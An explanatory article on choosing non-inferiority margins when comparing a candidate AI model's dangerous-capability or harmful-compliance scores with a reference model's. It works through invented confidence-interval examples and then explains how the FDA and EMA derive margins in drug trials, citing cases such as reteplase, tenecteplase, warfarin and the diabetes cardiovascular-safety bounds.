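# Setting a Non-Inferiority Margin for AI Dangerous-Capability and Propensity Scores

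## The non-inferiority test and the place of the margin in it

A non-inferiority test is a statistical procedure for showing that a new product is not worse than an established one by more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Medical researchers use it in drug trials, usually for ethical reasons, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). When an effective treatment already exists, giving some patients a placebo may expose them to serious harm, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one instead. The new drug does not have to work better. If it is cheaper or less toxic, a small loss of efficacy might be acceptable.

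People judging the safety of a new AI model can face the same kind of problem. A developer may want to release the model because it is more useful or costs less to run, without claiming that it is safer than its predecessor. The safety question is then whether the new model (the *candidate model*) is materially more dangerous than one that people have already accepted (the *reference model*).

The comparison uses a *risk score* for each model, which is any evaluation result on which higher means more dangerous. A risk score can measure either capability or propensity. A *capability score* measures what a model can do when made to try, for example the share of a set of cyberattack tasks that it solves. A *propensity score* measures how often a model does something harmful in given conditions, for example the share of harmful requests with which it complies. (The term has a different meaning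 in the statistics of observational studies.) *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so, and therefore has the capability without the propensity.

Evaluators have reason to measure both capabilities and propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) links capabilities to how much harm a system could do, and propensities to how likely it is to do it. General ability is also a poor proxy for propensity. In *PropensityBench* (2025), an evaluation of harmful tendencies in models acting as agents, the correlation between a model's general quality and its safety was only about 0.10. A candidate could therefore be no worse than its reference on one score and much worse on another,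 so each score needs its own test and margin. Any weakness in a score also weakens the test based on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers about hypothetical scenarios are unlikely to represent what the same model does when it acts as an agent with tools. If they are right, a candidate could pass a non-inferiority test on its answers and still behave worse than its reference as an agent.

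### Why "no significant difference" does not show "no worse"

Finding no statistically significant difference between two models on the same evaluation does not show that the candidate is no worse. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the two true scores were equal. If the data are not surprising, the models may be alike, or the evaluation may have been too small to detect the difference between them.

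In an invented example, an evaluator gives 100 harmful requests to each model, and the reference complies with 4 and the candidate with 8. The difference of 4 percentage points is far from statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2.6 to +10.6 points. A confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) explains that its guarantee applies to the method, so if evaluators repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Because this interval reaches +10.6 points, the data are compatible with a candidate far more dangerous than the reference. Reporting "no significant difference" would be accurate, but it would give readers unwarranted reassurance.

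Accepting every candidate that shows no significant difference also gives evaluators an incentive to run weak evaluations, because a difference is harder to detect with fewer requests. The mistake of treating a non-significant difference as proof of non-inferiority also occurs outside AI. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns against it because so many papers in those fields claim the same accuracy with fewer resources. In medicine, researchers have sometimes used the term "noninferiority" for inconclusive differences, according to *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*.

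A larger evaluation does not entirely remove the difficulty, because no finite sample can show that two scores are exactly equal. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority for medical readers, makes this point and explains that investigators instead choose a margin and try to show that any difference is smaller than it.

### The hypotheses and the rule for passing

Let *d* be the candidate's true risk score minus the reference's. "True" here means the score that each model would get over the whole range of requests or tasks from which the evaluator has drawn a sample. Since higher scores are worse, a positive *d* means that the candidate is more dangerous. Let δ, a number greater than zero, be the margin: the largest increase in the risk score that the evaluator is prepared to tolerate. The two hypotheses are

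H₀ (the null hypothesis): *d* ≥ δ, the candidate is worse by the margin or more;

H₁ (the alternative): *d* < δ, the candidate is better, the same, or worse by less than the margin.

The evaluator computes a two-sided 95% confidence interval for *d*. The candidate passes if the upper end of the interval lies below δ.

This reverses the burden of proof, because the starting assumption is now that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and that assumption has to be rejected using the data. A small or noisy evaluation produces a wide interval, which tends to extend past δ, so the candidate fails. In the example with 100 requests, it would fail at any margin of 10 points or less.

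Using the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval amounts to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. If the candidate's true score exceeds the reference's by exactly δ, the candidate will wrongly pass in about 2.5% of repeated evaluations, and less often if the true excess is greater. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both treat this level as the norm for drug trials. The EMA's current text on the subject, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), is a consultation draft.

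Most of the literature concerns outcomes on which higher is better, so the signs need some care. The FDA subtracts the new drug's effect from the control's and requires the upper end of the interval to lie below the margin. The EMA subtracts the control's effect from the new drug's and requires the interval to lie above −Δ, where Δ is the margin. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, follow the EMA's pattern when they compare the predictive performance of a candidate model with that of a reference model. Both patterns are the same test. The direction used here is the natural one for a harmful outcome, and *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives the same rule for deaths, which is to subtract the control's mortality from the new treatment's and compare the upper end of the interval with the margin. The closest medical parallel to the AI case is drug safety, which the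 EMA calls "non-inferior" when a trial shows that the drug does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount.

### A worked example

The following numbers are also invented. An evaluator puts 2,000 harmful requests to each model. The reference complies with 80 of them, or 4.0%, and the candidate with 92, or 4.6%. The observed difference is 0.6 percentage points. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

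√(0.040 × 0.960 / 2,000 + 0.046 × 0.954 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0064,

or about 0.64 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.6, which gives about −0.7 to +1.9 points.

The candidate passes at a margin of 2 points, because 1.9 is less than 2, but fails at a margin of 1 point with the same models, requests and answers. The observed difference, 0.6, is smaller than either margin. The candidate fails at 1 point because the data cannot rule out a true increase of up to 1.9. A failed non-inferiority test therefore does not show that the candidate is more dangerous, just as a statistically insignificant difference does not show that it is equally safe.

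This calculation assumes that the two models' results are independent. If both models answer the same 2,000 requests, their results will probably be correlated, since any model is more likely to comply with some requests than with others. Hong and colleagues show how to subtract this shared variation when calculating the variance of the difference. A positive correlation narrows the interval, so a candidate that failed at 1 point might then pass.

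A candidate can also be significantly worse than the reference and still pass. If the two rates stay at 4.0% and 4.6% but the evaluator uses 40,000 requests per model, the interval shrinks to about +0.3 to +0.9 points. The whole interval is above zero, so the evaluator can be confident that the candidate complies more often than the reference. It is also entirely below 1 point, so the candidate passes at both margins. The table compares this result with the earlier ones.

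| Requests per model (invented data) | Reference | Candidate | 95% interval for *d*, in points | Significant difference? | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.0% | −2.6 to +10.6 | No | Fails | Fails |
| 2,000 | 4.0% | 4.6% | −0.7 to +1.9 | No | Passes | Fails |
| 40,000 | 4.0% | 4.6% | +0.3 to +0.9 | Yes, candidate worse | Passes | Passes |

The two results in the last row are consistent. Significance concerns whether *d* differs from zero, while the non-inferiority test concerns whether *d* is below δ. Both can hold when the true difference lies between zero and δ and the interval is narrow enough to fit between them. The FDA includes such a result among its illustrations and describes the drug as actually inferior to the control even though it meets the standard. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority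 trials* adds that this is unlikely outside very large studies. It is more of a concern in AI evaluation, where an evaluator can easily generate more requests and answers, than in medicine, where every additional observation requires a patient.

Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, object to the asymmetry in how people describe such results. If the two models in the last row were swapped, the candidate would have the lower rate, and by the usual conventions its developer could call it superior to the reference, even though the gap lies within a margin that everybody had agreed to treat as unimportant. On their view, the candidate would be statistically better but not clinically better, since the reference could also claim non-inferiority. The same reasoning applies to AI models, so a developer should not advertise an improvement of 0.6 points if a worsening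 of that size is too small to count against a candidate.

"Non-inferior" therefore means "not worse by δ or more", which is weaker than it sounds, and a statement that omits δ conveys very little.

### Equivalence and absolute thresholds

An equivalence test checks whether two products differ by less than the margin in either direction. The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one against *d* ≤ −δ and the other against *d* ≥ δ, which amounts to checking that the whole confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. Patra and Jha explain that running each test at the 5% level corresponds to a 90% interval; the EMA asks for 95%. Equivalence is the right standard for a generic drug, which has to match the original, but it would be wrong for a risk score because a candidate much safer than the reference would fail.

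An absolute threshold compares the candidate's score with a fixed level instead of a reference model's score. The two standards can give different results. In the example with 2,000 requests, the candidate passes the non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin, but the 95% interval for its own rate runs from about 3.7% to 5.5%, so it would not satisfy a requirement to show a rate below 5%. A candidate may also be no worse than a reference that was itself far too dangerous.

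The European Union's Code of Practice for AI models contains both an absolute and a comparative standard. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the absolute standard requires providers to keep assessing and mitigating until every systemic risk they have identified is at an acceptable level. The comparative standard, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, exempts models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" from a duty to publish summaries of their safety documentation. "Similarly" implies some tolerance for a worse result, and a margin is a way to state how much.

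### Where the number comes from

In the worked example, the test's result depends on whether δ is 2 points or 1, and the 4,000 answers cannot settle which to use. Regulators want the margin fixed before anyone sees the data because an evaluator who looked at the interval first could always choose a margin just above its upper end. A margin fixed in advance can still be the wrong size. A margin of 2 points would allow the rate of harmful answers to rise from 4% to just under 6%, an increase of almost half.

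General advice on choosing the margin is of limited help. Hong and colleagues want a substantively meaningful threshold, informed by knowledge of the field. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a concrete criterion, such as a service agreement or an energy budget, over a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of machine-learning decision models that uses the same pass rule as above, adopts 2 points for its accuracy comparisons and recommends a smaller margin to anyone for whom a wrong action is much worse than a review. This is sensible, but the evaluator still has to work out how much smaller. Drug regulators go further, deriving an upper limit for the margin, M1, from the measured effect of the control drug, and a stricter one, M2, from clinical judgement. What could provide a similar basis for choosing 2 points, 1 point or some other margin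 for a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests?

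## How drug regulators derive a margin from a control's effect

A drug company usually runs a non-inferiority trial to prove that its new drug works better than no treatment. The trial has no placebo group, so it compares the new drug only with the control, an established drug. If the control has no effect on the patients in the trial, a new drug that matches it has no effect either. Regulators therefore use evidence from outside the trial to estimate the control's effect, and they derive the margin from that estimate.

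The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect over placebo that the control is expected to have in the new trial. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect. In one of the agency's illustrations, a disease clears up in 30% of patients on placebo and 40% of patients on the control, so M1 is 10 percentage points. If doctors want the new drug to keep at least half the benefit, M2 is 5 points. The share the new drug must keep, here 50%, is the *preserved fraction*.

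The *fixed-margin approach* is to derive M1 from past trials, reduce it to M2, and then test the new trial against M2. Choices at each step can make the margin larger or smaller.

### Pooling past trials to get M1

The FDA wants companies to start by pooling the control drug's placebo-controlled trials in a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the estimates of several studies, and to include the trials that found no effect. Dropping a failed trial without a very good reason would exaggerate the control's effect and make M1 too large. If the trials disagree by more than chance would explain, the analysis should allow the true effect to vary between them, which generally widens the confidence interval and lowers M1.

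M1 is normally the end of the pooled 95% interval closest to "no effect", rather than the pooled estimate, because the estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, and an overestimate is dangerous. If M1 is 10 points but the control's real effect is only 6, a trial could rule out a 10-point loss for a drug that is no better than placebo. When there is only one past trial, nobody can tell how much the effect varies between trials. The FDA suggests a 99% interval as a cautious alternative in that case, but warns that the resulting margin often requires a very large new trial.

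Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows how the calculation works when the outcome is a ratio. Six trials published between 1989 and 1993 compared it with placebo in patients with an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation). The pooled relative risk of a stroke or similar event was 0.361, so patients on warfarin had about 36% as many events as patients on placebo. The 95% interval ran from 0.248 to 0.527. The cautious estimate is the upper end, 0.527, which is a 47% reduction in events. At that value, patients without warfarin would have 1/0.527 = 1.898 times as many events as patients with it, so M1 is a ratio of 1.898.

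The same procedure can show that no margin exists. Six large trials tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack. In five, fewer patients died on aspirin than on placebo, with relative risks between 0.70 and 0.83, but in the largest, which had more than 4,500 patients, slightly more died on aspirin. The pooled relative risk was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.08. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, the FDA concludes that aspirin cannot serve as the control in a non-inferiority trial with death as the outcome. Excluding the largest trial would have produced a usable margin, but the agency considers this invalid without a clinical or scientific reason other than the trial's result.

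### The constancy assumption and discounting

To use even a precise estimate from past trials in a new one, regulators have to assume that the control works as well in the new trial as it did in the past ones. They call this the *constancy assumption*. Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, therefore wants the evidence on the control's effect to be relevant to the new trial's setting, as well as to show a substantial effect and estimate it precisely.

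The assumption can fail because the patients, the dose, the definition of the outcome or the patients' other care has changed. ACE inhibitors, which treat heart failure, reduced deaths in repeated trials in which patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Doctors have since added beta blockers and spironolactone to the standard treatment. According to the FDA, nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors would still have their earlier effect when taken with these drugs. A confidence interval does not account for this uncertainty, because it reflects only the variation in the data already collected.

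One response is to discount M1, which means setting it below the bound from the past trials. The FDA advises against automatic discounts, such as deciding to "take half". It asks companies to name the specific concern and use any relevant data. For example, if the control worked less well in women than in men, and the new trial has many more women than the old ones, companies can use the past results for each sex to adjust M1. Some evidence, such as close pharmacological similarity between the new drug and the control, justifies a smaller discount.

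Discounting and choosing a preserved fraction both reduce the margin. The discount accounts for doubt about how large the control's effect is in the new trial, while the preserved fraction reflects how much of that effect patients could acceptably lose. A company that halves the lower bound "to be safe" and calls the result M2 has not necessarily justified either reduction. The quality of the new trial also matters, because careless work can hide a real difference between two drugs (a problem of assay sensitivity).

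### Choosing M2, and why it cannot exceed M1

After fixing M1, the company and the regulator set M2 by deciding how much of the control's effect the new drug has to keep. This clinical judgement depends on how serious the outcome is and whether it is reversible. The FDA generally expects a stricter M2 when treatment failure leads to death or another irreversible outcome. Companies had complained that the agency's 2010 draft guidance defined M2 vaguely and subjectively, according to Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*.

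M2 can never be larger than M1, even if doctors would accept a larger loss. Suppose a control cures only 1 more patient in 100 than placebo does, and doctors regard a difference of 2 in 100 as unimportant. A trial that rules out a loss of 2 percentage points would satisfy the doctors, but the new drug could still be almost 1 point worse than placebo. The trial would therefore not show that the drug works, even if the doctors are right that the difference is small.

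Missing M1 is therefore more serious than missing M2. A trial that fails to rule out M1 gives no assurance that the drug has any effect, and the FDA compares accepting it to accepting a placebo-controlled trial whose result was not statistically significant. A trial that rules out M1 but narrowly misses M2 shows that the drug works but leaves some doubt about whether it works well enough. The FDA may accept such a result, for example when the trial rules out a loss of 52% of M1 but not of 50%. The table applies these rules to the illustration above, in which M1 is 10 points and M2 is 5.

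| Upper end of the 95% interval for the loss in cure rate (invented) | What the trial shows |
|---|---|
| 4 points | The drug works and keeps at least half of the control's effect |
| 5.2 points | The drug works, and whether it keeps enough is open to judgement |
| 8 points | The drug works, but it may have lost most of the control's effect |
| 12 points | There is no adequate evidence that the drug works |

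All four readings depend on the control having an effect of 10 points in the new trial. If its true effect were 8 points, ruling out a loss of 5 would still show that the new drug has some effect, but not that it keeps half of the control's effect.

### Reteplase and a margin in percentage points

The FDA used the fixed-margin approach to judge reteplase, a drug that dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, against streptokinase, an older drug of the same type. In the pooled placebo-controlled trials, streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% bound of 2.1 points. The FDA used this lower bound as M1. It then decided on clinical grounds that a new drug should lose no more than half of M1, so M2 was 1.05 points.

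The company compared reteplase with streptokinase in the INJECT trial. To pass, the trial had to rule out an increase in mortality of 1.05 percentage points or more on reteplase. It did, and reteplase reached the market. The 95% interval was one-sided, so the test was at the 5% level instead of the usual 2.5%.

The trade article *Trials demonstrate clot-busting superiority* said that keeping at least 50% of an older drug's benefit would not sound like a stunning victory to most people. The margin is somewhat stricter than that 50% suggests, because the FDA took half of the lower bound rather than half of the estimate. If streptokinase's true effect is 2.6 points, a new drug that loses 1.05 points keeps about 60% of it. The margin still amounts to 105 additional deaths per 10,000 patients, and the percentage alone can't establish whether that is tolerable.

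### Tenecteplase and the move to ratios

The margin of 1.05 points had a weakness that became important for later drugs. In the streptokinase trials, mortality in the placebo groups fell over time. A European Medicines Agency paper on clot-dissolving drugs also reports a substantial decrease in hospital deaths from heart attacks as treatment improved, and puts the drugs' benefit at a relative reduction of around 20%. If the relative reduction stays the same while fewer patients die overall, the reduction in percentage points shrinks.

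This undermines a fixed difference, as a hypothetical example shows. If 13% of patients die on placebo and 10.4% on the control, the control reduces mortality by 2.6 points, or 20%. Suppose better general care later halves both rates, to 6.5% and 5.2%. The relative reduction is still 20%, but the effect is now only 1.3 points. A new drug that loses 1.05 of those points has lost about 80% of the control's benefit, although the margin was supposed to preserve half. If mortality fell further, the margin could exceed the control's whole effect, and a drug no better than placebo could pass.

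For later clot-dissolving drugs, the FDA therefore expressed the margin as a ratio of death rates, using tenecteplase as its example. Past trials indicated that the control, alteplase, reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo, so M1 was a relative reduction of 0.22. The agency again required that the new drug keep at least half of that reduction, or 0.11, so the risk of death on tenecteplase could be at most 0.89 times the risk on placebo.

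The new trial, ASSENT II, had no placebo group, so this limit had to become a limit on tenecteplase compared with alteplase. Dividing one relative risk by the other removes the placebo rate:

(tenecteplase / placebo) ÷ (alteplase / placebo) = 0.89 / 0.78 ≈ 1.14.

Tenecteplase would pass if the trial ruled out a death rate 1.14 times that of alteplase. The observed upper limit, again from a one-sided 95% interval, was 1.104, and the drug gained approval. Multiplying 1.104 by 0.78 gives about 0.86, so using the cautious limit from each set of data, tenecteplase cuts the risk of death by 14%, almost two thirds of the 22% reduction credited to alteplase.

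A ratio is better than a difference only if the control's relative effect is more stable. The warfarin trials provide some evidence that it was. In one trial, whose patients had all recently had a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, there were 13.3 events per 100 patient-years on placebo and 4.1 on warfarin. In another trial, with lower-risk patients, there were 5.0 and 1.8. The difference was about 9 events in the first population and 3 in the second, but the ratios were similar, at 0.31 and 0.37. The FDA reports the same pattern in cardiovascular trials more generally, but this is an empirical finding about those outcomes, not a mathematical reason to prefer ratios everywhere. When the placebo rate changes, the ratio and the difference cannot both stay constant, so anyone who relies on the constancy assumption must first decide which one to treat as constant.

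Working with ratios also makes "half of the effect" ambiguous. For tenecteplase, the FDA halved the reduction in relative risk. For warfarin, it halved the logarithm of M1, which is the same as taking the square root of M1 (1.898), and obtained an M2 of 1.378. The tenecteplase method would have given an M2 of about 1.45. Each M2 preserves 50% of the effect on its own scale, so a company that states a preserved fraction also needs to state the scale.

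The choice made no difference in the warfarin case. The trial comparing ximelagatran, a new drug, with warfarin gave a relative risk of 1.39 (95% interval 0.91 to 2.12). The upper end of that interval exceeds both versions of M2. It also exceeds M1, so the trial did not even establish that ximelagatran was better than placebo.

### The customary values

Two conventions have emerged from decisions like these. M2 is usually half of M1 in cardiovascular trials and a difference of 10 to 15 percentage points in antibiotic trials. The FDA gives reasons for both, some of them practical.

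In cardiovascular medicine the control's effect is often small, so losing more than half of it would leave little. Requiring a new drug to preserve much more than half would be clinically reasonable in some cases, but the trials would become impractically large, because the number of patients needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin. Preserving 75% of the effect instead of 50% halves the margin and so requires about four times as many patients. The FDA acknowledges that this is partly why 50% is typical. The convention therefore partly reflects what companies can afford to test, which is a weak reason to treat it as a standard of acceptable loss.

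Antibiotics usually have a much larger effect, so a margin of 10 points can still leave most of it intact. For bacterial pneumonia acquired outside hospital, the FDA had no placebo-controlled trials, only three observational studies, the most recent from the 1960s. In the two large studies, about 31% and 41% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of patients on various antibacterial drugs. The third had only 17 untreated patients, of whom 82% died. These figures are too old and uncertain for a formal calculation of M1, but the gap is so wide that the FDA considers a margin of about 10 points for mortality valid. It would not accept the same reasoning for a narrow gap. If past recovery rates were 40% without treatment and 55% with it, a change in how doctors defined the disease or in the other care patients received could easily explain the difference.

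Neither number makes sense outside its own field. A margin of 10 points in the reteplase trial would have been almost four times streptokinase's whole effect on mortality. A customary margin is defensible only if the control's effect is about as large as in the cases that established the custom.

### The synthesis approach

The fixed-margin approach analyzes the past trials first, then the new trial. The *synthesis approach* instead combines both sets of data in one calculation to estimate how the new drug would have compared with placebo if the new trial had included a placebo group. The company specifies the preserved fraction in advance, but not M1 or M2.

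The calculation is easiest to follow with an outcome on which higher is better. Let *A* be the control's estimated advantage over placebo in the past trials, with standard error SE_H, and let *B* be the new drug's estimated advantage over the control in the new trial, with standard error SE_N. (*B* is negative if the new drug did worse.) If the constancy assumption holds, the new drug's advantage over placebo is *A* + *B*. Because the two estimates come from independent data, the standard error of their sum is √(SE_H² + SE_N²), and the synthesis approach requires

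*A* + *B* − 1.96 × √(SE_H² + SE_N²) > 0.

In the fixed-margin approach, M1 is *A* − 1.96 × SE_H. The new trial passes against M1 if the lower end of its interval, *B* − 1.96 × SE_N, is above −M1. Rearranging this condition gives

*A* + *B* − 1.96 × (SE_H + SE_N) > 0.

The fixed-margin approach differs only in adding the standard errors directly. Their sum is always larger than the square root of the sum of their squares, so the fixed-margin approach is harder to pass.

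The EMA's draft guideline of October 2025 gives an example in which past trials show that the control is better than placebo by 13 units, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16. The largest possible margin is the lower bound of that interval, 10. A margin of 4 would preserve (10 − 4)/10 = 60% of that lower bound. The new trial then finds the new drug better than the control by 5 units, with an interval from −1 to 11. The drug passes because −1 is above −4.

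The standard errors in this example are 1.53 for the past trials and 3.06 for the new one. The fixed-margin approach adds them to get 4.59, while the synthesis formula gives 3.42. Both approaches give an estimate that the new drug is 18 units better than placebo, but the 95% interval is 9.0 to 27.0 with the fixed-margin approach and 11.3 to 24.7 with the synthesis approach. The drug passes under both, even when the synthesis approach requires it to preserve 60% of the control's effect.

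To test whether ximelagatran preserved half of warfarin's effect, the FDA calculated a statistic that had to be below −1.96 for the drug to pass. Ximelagatran failed with both the synthesis approach, which gave −0.789, and the fixed-margin standard error, which gave −0.618.

How much stricter the fixed-margin approach is depends on the two standard errors, and the difference is greatest, a factor of about 1.41, when they are equal. In that case, if the control's effect is exactly constant and the data are approximately normal, a drug with no effect would pass against M1 only about 0.3% of the time, allowing for chance in both the past and the new trials, compared with 2.5% under the synthesis approach. The FDA regards this extra strictness as a useful allowance for small departures from constancy. The EMA doubts that it is always sufficient, since its size depends on the new trial's standard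 error, which is unknown at the planning stage. This is a good objection, because the allowance almost disappears if the past trials were so large that SE_H is close to zero, even if medical care has changed completely since then.

The two regulators therefore use the synthesis approach differently. The FDA generally wants the fixed-margin approach for M1, where a mistake would mean approving an ineffective drug, and permits synthesis for M2. The EMA might accept synthesis, if sufficiently justified, to show that a drug is better than placebo, provided the preserved fraction is notably larger than zero. It considers only a fixed margin suitable for showing that a drug is not unacceptably worse than the control, because doctors cannot judge whether a loss of effect is acceptable unless its size is stated.

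The FDA used synthesis, for example, to evaluate Xeloda, a cancer drug. The control was a combination of fluorouracil and leucovorin. No placebo-controlled trials of the combination existed, but ten trials had compared it with fluorouracil alone. Patients given fluorouracil alone died at 1.264 times the rate of those given the combination, with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.46. The agency regarded this as a conservative estimate of the combination's effect, since fluorouracil probably has some effect of its own.

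Two trials then compared Xeloda with the combination, and the FDA wanted evidence that Xeloda kept at least half of the effect on survival. One trial met this standard by ruling out a loss of more than 39%, but the other could rule out only a loss of more than 90%. The agency says it relaxed the criterion because two trials were available. It also took into account that tumours responded more often to Xeloda and that Xeloda is chemically very similar to fluorouracil. This flexibility applied to M2, where the agency allows judgement.

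### A fraction is not a clinical justification

In all these cases, someone chose a percentage of the control's effect and treated the result as the acceptable loss. The EMA draft restricts this practice by separating two claims a company may want to make. The first, which the EMA calls *absolute efficacy*, is that the new drug is better than placebo. The second, *relative efficacy*, is that the new drug is not worse than the control by more than a clinically acceptable amount.

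For absolute efficacy, the EMA accepts a preserved fraction and usually expects it to be clearly above 0%, in case the control works less well than it used to. The FDA handles that risk mainly by discounting. For relative efficacy, the EMA does not consider a fraction sufficient, and the company has to explain what losing the rest of the effect would mean for patients.

The loss that patients suffer depends on the size of the control's effect as well as on the fraction of it that the new drug must preserve. Suppose that a disease kills 60% of untreated patients and 10% of patients on the control. A new drug that preserves half of the control's effect could have a death rate of 35%. It would clearly be better than no treatment, but doctors would be unlikely to prescribe it in place of the control. The same 50% is customary for heart drugs, where it may correspond to about one additional death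 per 100 patients.

The EMA asks companies to justify the margin rather than simply choose a fraction of the control's effect. They should cite differences that other trials in the same field found relevant or irrelevant, relate the margin to outcomes that matter to patients, and consult experts or patient representatives when evidence is sparse. The margin should also be considerably smaller than the effect of the least effective treatment that doctors still accept as effective. Two companies could follow these requirements and arrive at different margins, but each must describe the loss it proposes to tolerate, so that others can dispute it.

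The EMA's reluctance to accept fractions predates its 2025 draft. Commenters on the FDA's 2010 draft pointed out that the EMA's guideline already rejected a margin set as a percentage of the control's effect, even for trials meant only to show superiority to placebo. They asked whether the regulators planned to harmonise their standards for international trials. Their comments are available from EFSPI (2025), a European federation of pharmaceutical industry statisticians. The EMA's 2025 draft moves closer to the FDA by accepting a fraction for showing superiority to placebo, but keeps the objection for relative efficacy.

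The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) could still change. The consultation closed on 31 May 2026, the guideline's web page still listed it as a draft in August, and there was no sign of a final version by early October. The 2005 guideline that it would replace presumably still applies.

The two agencies disagree most sharply about whether the feasible size of a trial should influence the margin. The FDA accepts that it influences M2 and that companies often settle on 50% for this reason. The EMA considers it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin just because a trial can achieve it. If no feasible trial can rule out a clinically relevant loss, the company should acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate relative efficacy to the expected standard. The EMA's position is more demanding, and it keeps the acceptable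 loss separate from the difficulty of measuring it. The EMA also requires a clinical justification for margins in safety comparisons, which should be based on grounds such as an acceptable increase in risk.

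## How drug trials set margins for added harm

M1 and M2 limit how much less benefit a new drug may provide than an established one. In its 2016 guidance on these margins, the FDA says it is not making recommendations about using non-inferiority designs to judge safety. An AI risk score measures harm, so a closer precedent is a group of trials in which drug companies had to rule out a specified increase in heart attacks, hospital admissions or deaths.

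These trials compare how often a harmful event occurs on the new drug and on a comparator, which can be a placebo, no treatment or another drug. There is no benefit to preserve, so an upper limit like M1 cannot be derived from past trials. The margin is the largest increase in risk that somebody is prepared to accept. The EMA asks for a clinical justification because data alone cannot show that, for example, a 30% increase in heart attacks is acceptable.

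A safety trial that compares a drug with a placebo is simpler in one respect, because it measures the added harm directly and doesn't need the constancy assumption. Poor trial conduct can still hide the harm, for example if many patients stop taking the drug.

### The 1.8 and 1.3 bounds for diabetes drugs

The FDA approves drugs for type 2 diabetes mainly because they lower blood sugar. Rosiglitazone, one such drug, was widely prescribed until a published analysis suggested that it increased the risk of heart attack. In *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes*, Krentz and Hompesch describe this experience as the main reason for the rules the agency issued in December 2008.

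The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) required companies to estimate a risk ratio, the rate of cardiovascular events on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. The events had to include heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The next step depended on the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval.

| Upper end of the interval before approval | What the FDA expected |
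|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | Another large safety trial before the company applied for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | If benefits outweighed risks, approval followed by a trial to show that the upper end was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | If benefits outweighed risks, approval, generally without a further cardiovascular trial |

The agency added that a company should not rely on the upper end of the interval alone. An estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the interval ended below 1.8. On the usual logarithmic scale, such an interval would start at about 1.25 or higher, so the drug would meet the 1.8 limit even though its risk was statistically significantly higher than the control's.

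The FDA said it required the assessment because cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in people with diabetes, but it did not explain in the guidance why it chose 1.8 and 1.3 as the limits. A practical reason for having two limits may be the number of events each one requires. If a drug does not change the risk and the trial has two equal groups, a 90% chance of passing requires about 42/(ln *M*)² events in total, where ln *M* is the natural logarithm of the margin. That is about 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and 611 for a margin of 1.3. Requiring the stricter limit before approval would have made companies collect five times as many events.

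The looser bound gives less protection. With 122 events, a drug that truly increased the risk by 30% would still have a more than 40% chance of meeting the 1.8 bound.

### What a ratio permits in absolute numbers

The same ratio allows more additional events when the events are already more common. The table applies the two diabetes bounds to two invented groups of patients.

| Events per 1,000 patients a year without the drug | Additional events at a ratio of 1.3 | Additional events at a ratio of 1.8 |
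|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 30 | 9 | 24 |

A trial has to rule out increases this large, though no one expects them. Even so, a limit of 1.8 allows six times as many additional events per patient in the higher-risk group as in the lower-risk group. If a million higher-risk patients took the drug, the limit would allow 24,000 additional events a year. To keep the limit at 4 additional events per 1,000 patients in both groups, the FDA would have needed a ratio of about 1.13 for the higher-risk group.

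The FDA wanted companies to include older patients and patients with advanced disease or impaired kidneys, because they would probably take the drug after approval and because they have more events, which makes a ratio easier to test. When the base rate is high, a given increase in the ratio also means more additional people harmed, so whoever sets the margin should work out both the ratio and the absolute increase in harm.

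### Why the FDA withdrew the diabetes bounds

By October 2018, companies had completed cardiovascular outcome trials for eight drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk* (2018). The FDA then asked an advisory committee to discuss whether its recommendations, including the two bounds, were still appropriate. None of the trials had found an increased risk of ischaemic events, which result from a blocked blood supply, and some had found a reduction. As a result, the FDA approved Jardiance and Victoza for reducing cardiovascular risk, according to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals.

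Committee members wanted post-approval requirements to depend on signs of danger found during a drug's development, rather than apply equally to every drug. They also wanted safety data on more than atherosclerotic events, which are caused by clogged arteries. This second point is a criticism of the outcome being measured rather than the margin, because a strict limit on one type of harm provides no assurance about others.

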